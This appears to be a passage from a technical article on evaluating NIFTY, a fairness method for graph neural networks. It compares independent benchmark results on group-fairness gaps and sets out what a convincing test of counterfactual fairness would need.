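An unsuitable rule for choosing which training round to keep can also select a useless model that scores well on fairness. When Qian and colleagues used AUROC to choose FairGNN's round on the basketball network, ΔSP and ΔEO were both zero, but F1 was also zero and accuracy was 47.89%, because the model had put every player in the lower salary class.

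One proposed rule chooses the training round for every method. Among the rounds in which accuracy, AUROC and F1 each reach a set share of their best validation value, it picks the one with the smallest sum of ΔSP and ΔEO, which measure gaps between groups. The share starts at 95% and falls in steps to 90%, but the algorithm as printed always continues to 90%, so the stricter levels have no effect. Using the same rule for all methods makes comparisons fairer. However, this rule favors models with small gaps between groups, and a counterfactually fair model can have a large gap.

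### Independent benchmarks

Researchers who did not develop NIFTY have tested it several times. Dong and colleagues published a benchmark of ten methods on seven graphs in July 2024. Sasaki (2025) tested seven methods and an ordinary GNN on nine graphs in *Benchmarking Fairness-aware Graph Neural Networks in Knowledge Graphs*. The table compares their results with earlier results. Each cell gives ΔSP for a GCN without NIFTY and then with it.

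| Test | Recidivism | Credit | Pokec-z | Pokec-n |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agarwal and colleagues | 8.49 → 3.16 | 10.76 → 12.40 | not tested | not tested |
| Ma and colleagues | 7.5 → 3.6 | 10.8 → 10.6 | not tested | not tested |
| Qian and colleagues | 7.43 → 5.04 | 11.47 → 8.56 | 4.76 → 3.51 | 7.84 → 5.66 |
| Dong and colleagues | 8.54 → 7.88 | 20.6 → 12.5 | 10.4 → 2.48 | 14.7 → 2.42 |
| Sasaki | 8.26 → 8.78 | 3.81 → 4.69 | 6.32 → 6.43 | 2.59 → 3.84 |

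On Recidivism, all five tests report a similar ΔSP for the ordinary GCN, between 7.4 and 8.6, but NIFTY's ranges from 3.16 to 8.78. On Credit, even the GCN's ΔSP varies fivefold, partly because the graphs differ. Sasaki's low ΔSP values on Credit probably come from approving almost everyone, since the GCN's accuracy is 78.15% and approving everyone would give 77.9%. The tests may also use different prediction tasks on Pokec. On Pokec-n, the GCN's accuracy is 70% in Qian and colleagues' test and 89% in Sasaki's, although both use the same 66,569 users.

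In Dong and colleagues' benchmark, NIFTY's smaller gaps come with a lower AUROC on six of the seven graphs. Two of the graphs are new and link coauthors of research papers. On the smaller, with 39,424 people, NIFTY lowers ΔSP from 7.28 to 3.25 and AUROC from 81.95 to 79.28. On the larger, with 129,726 people, it lowers ΔSP only from 6.75 to 5.86. FairWalk, an older method that ignores features and balances the groups in random walks along the links, has a smaller ΔSP than NIFTY on six of the seven graphs, though its AUROC is lower on five. Each result is an average of only three runs.

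In Sasaki's tests, by contrast, NIFTY has a larger ΔSP than the ordinary network on eight of the nine graphs when both use a GCN and a rule that keeps the most accurate round, though two of the increases are about a tenth of a point or less. NIFTY is also more accurate on seven of the nine. Three of the graphs come from knowledge graphs, which are databases of facts about people and things. Their links are real relationships, such as parent and child, and the task is to predict a person's occupation. Undersampling, a simple method of balancing the training data by leaving some of it out, lowers ΔSP on the smaller version of Pokec-n from 7.89 to 3.72 without losing accuracy, while NIFTY raises it to 9.42.

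The two benchmarks probably disagree partly because they selected models differently. Dong and colleagues kept the settings with the lowest validation loss, whereas Sasaki stopped training at the highest accuracy for these results. If Sasaki also chose settings for high accuracy, NIFTY's similarity loss may have received a small weight, which would make NIFTY behave much like an ordinary GNN.

Sasaki estimated how much of the variation in ΔSP comes from the fairness method, the type of GNN and the stopping rule. On Credit and Recidivism, the method accounts for 55% and the stopping rule for 38%. On the knowledge graphs they are almost equal, at 48.5% and 47.4%. The stopping rule accounts for only 15% on the Pokec graphs.

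Averaging over stopping rules could hide a good combination, so Sasaki also looked for Pareto-optimal results, those that no other result matches or beats on every measure. NIFTY has none on Credit or Recidivism, whereas the ordinary networks have one on Credit and two on Recidivism. NIFTY does better on the four Pokec graphs, where it has 21 to the ordinary networks' 10.

Neither benchmark measures counterfactual fairness, which is whether NIFTY would treat a person the same way if her sensitive attribute had been different. Dong and colleagues classify NIFTY as a method for group fairness, and Sasaki lists the missing measure as a limitation. The benchmarks are therefore evidence only about whether NIFTY narrows gaps between groups, which it does in some set-ups but not in others.

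### What a convincing test would contain

A convincing test needs a network whose links exist independently of the features, such as family ties or payments. It also needs to compare NIFTY with simple baselines: the same GNN with the attribute column deleted, a neural network that ignores the links, and a version of NIFTY that keeps the noise and weight normalisation but drops the flip. If NIFTY doesn't beat these, the flipped records have added nothing.

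Tests on artificial graphs should include cases that don't suit the method. A researcher could generate one graph in which the sensitive attribute affects nothing else, and others in which it affects only features, only links, both, or the label as well. Running every method on all of these graphs would show how badly each method fails when its assumptions are wrong.

Any test that redraws links needs a control that redraws them without changing the attribute. Suppose 6% of predictions change when a researcher changes the attribute and redraws the links, and 5% change when they only redraw the links. Most of the 6% then comes from the redrawing. On real data, the researcher should also compute counterfactuals under several causal models that fit the data equally well, including pairs like models A and B, and report the range of results.

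*Testing Individual Fairness in Graph Neural Networks* (Nasiri, 2025) proposes generating natural test cases that preserve people's number of links and the make-up of their neighbourhoods. This would exclude some absurd records. But if the attribute affects whom people know, a true counterfactual may have a different neighbourhood, and the constraint would exclude that counterfactual too. Nasiri also defines discrimination by changing only the protected attribute, so the test measures the direct effect.

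The researcher should fix one rule for choosing models before seeing any results, and report each group's approval rate alongside ΔSP so that readers can spot a model that approves everyone. When approval rates are near 50%, the test set also needs about 4,800 people in each group to estimate ΔSP to within 2 percentage points at 95% confidence. Comparing two models on the same people may require fewer, because some of the sampling error cancels out.
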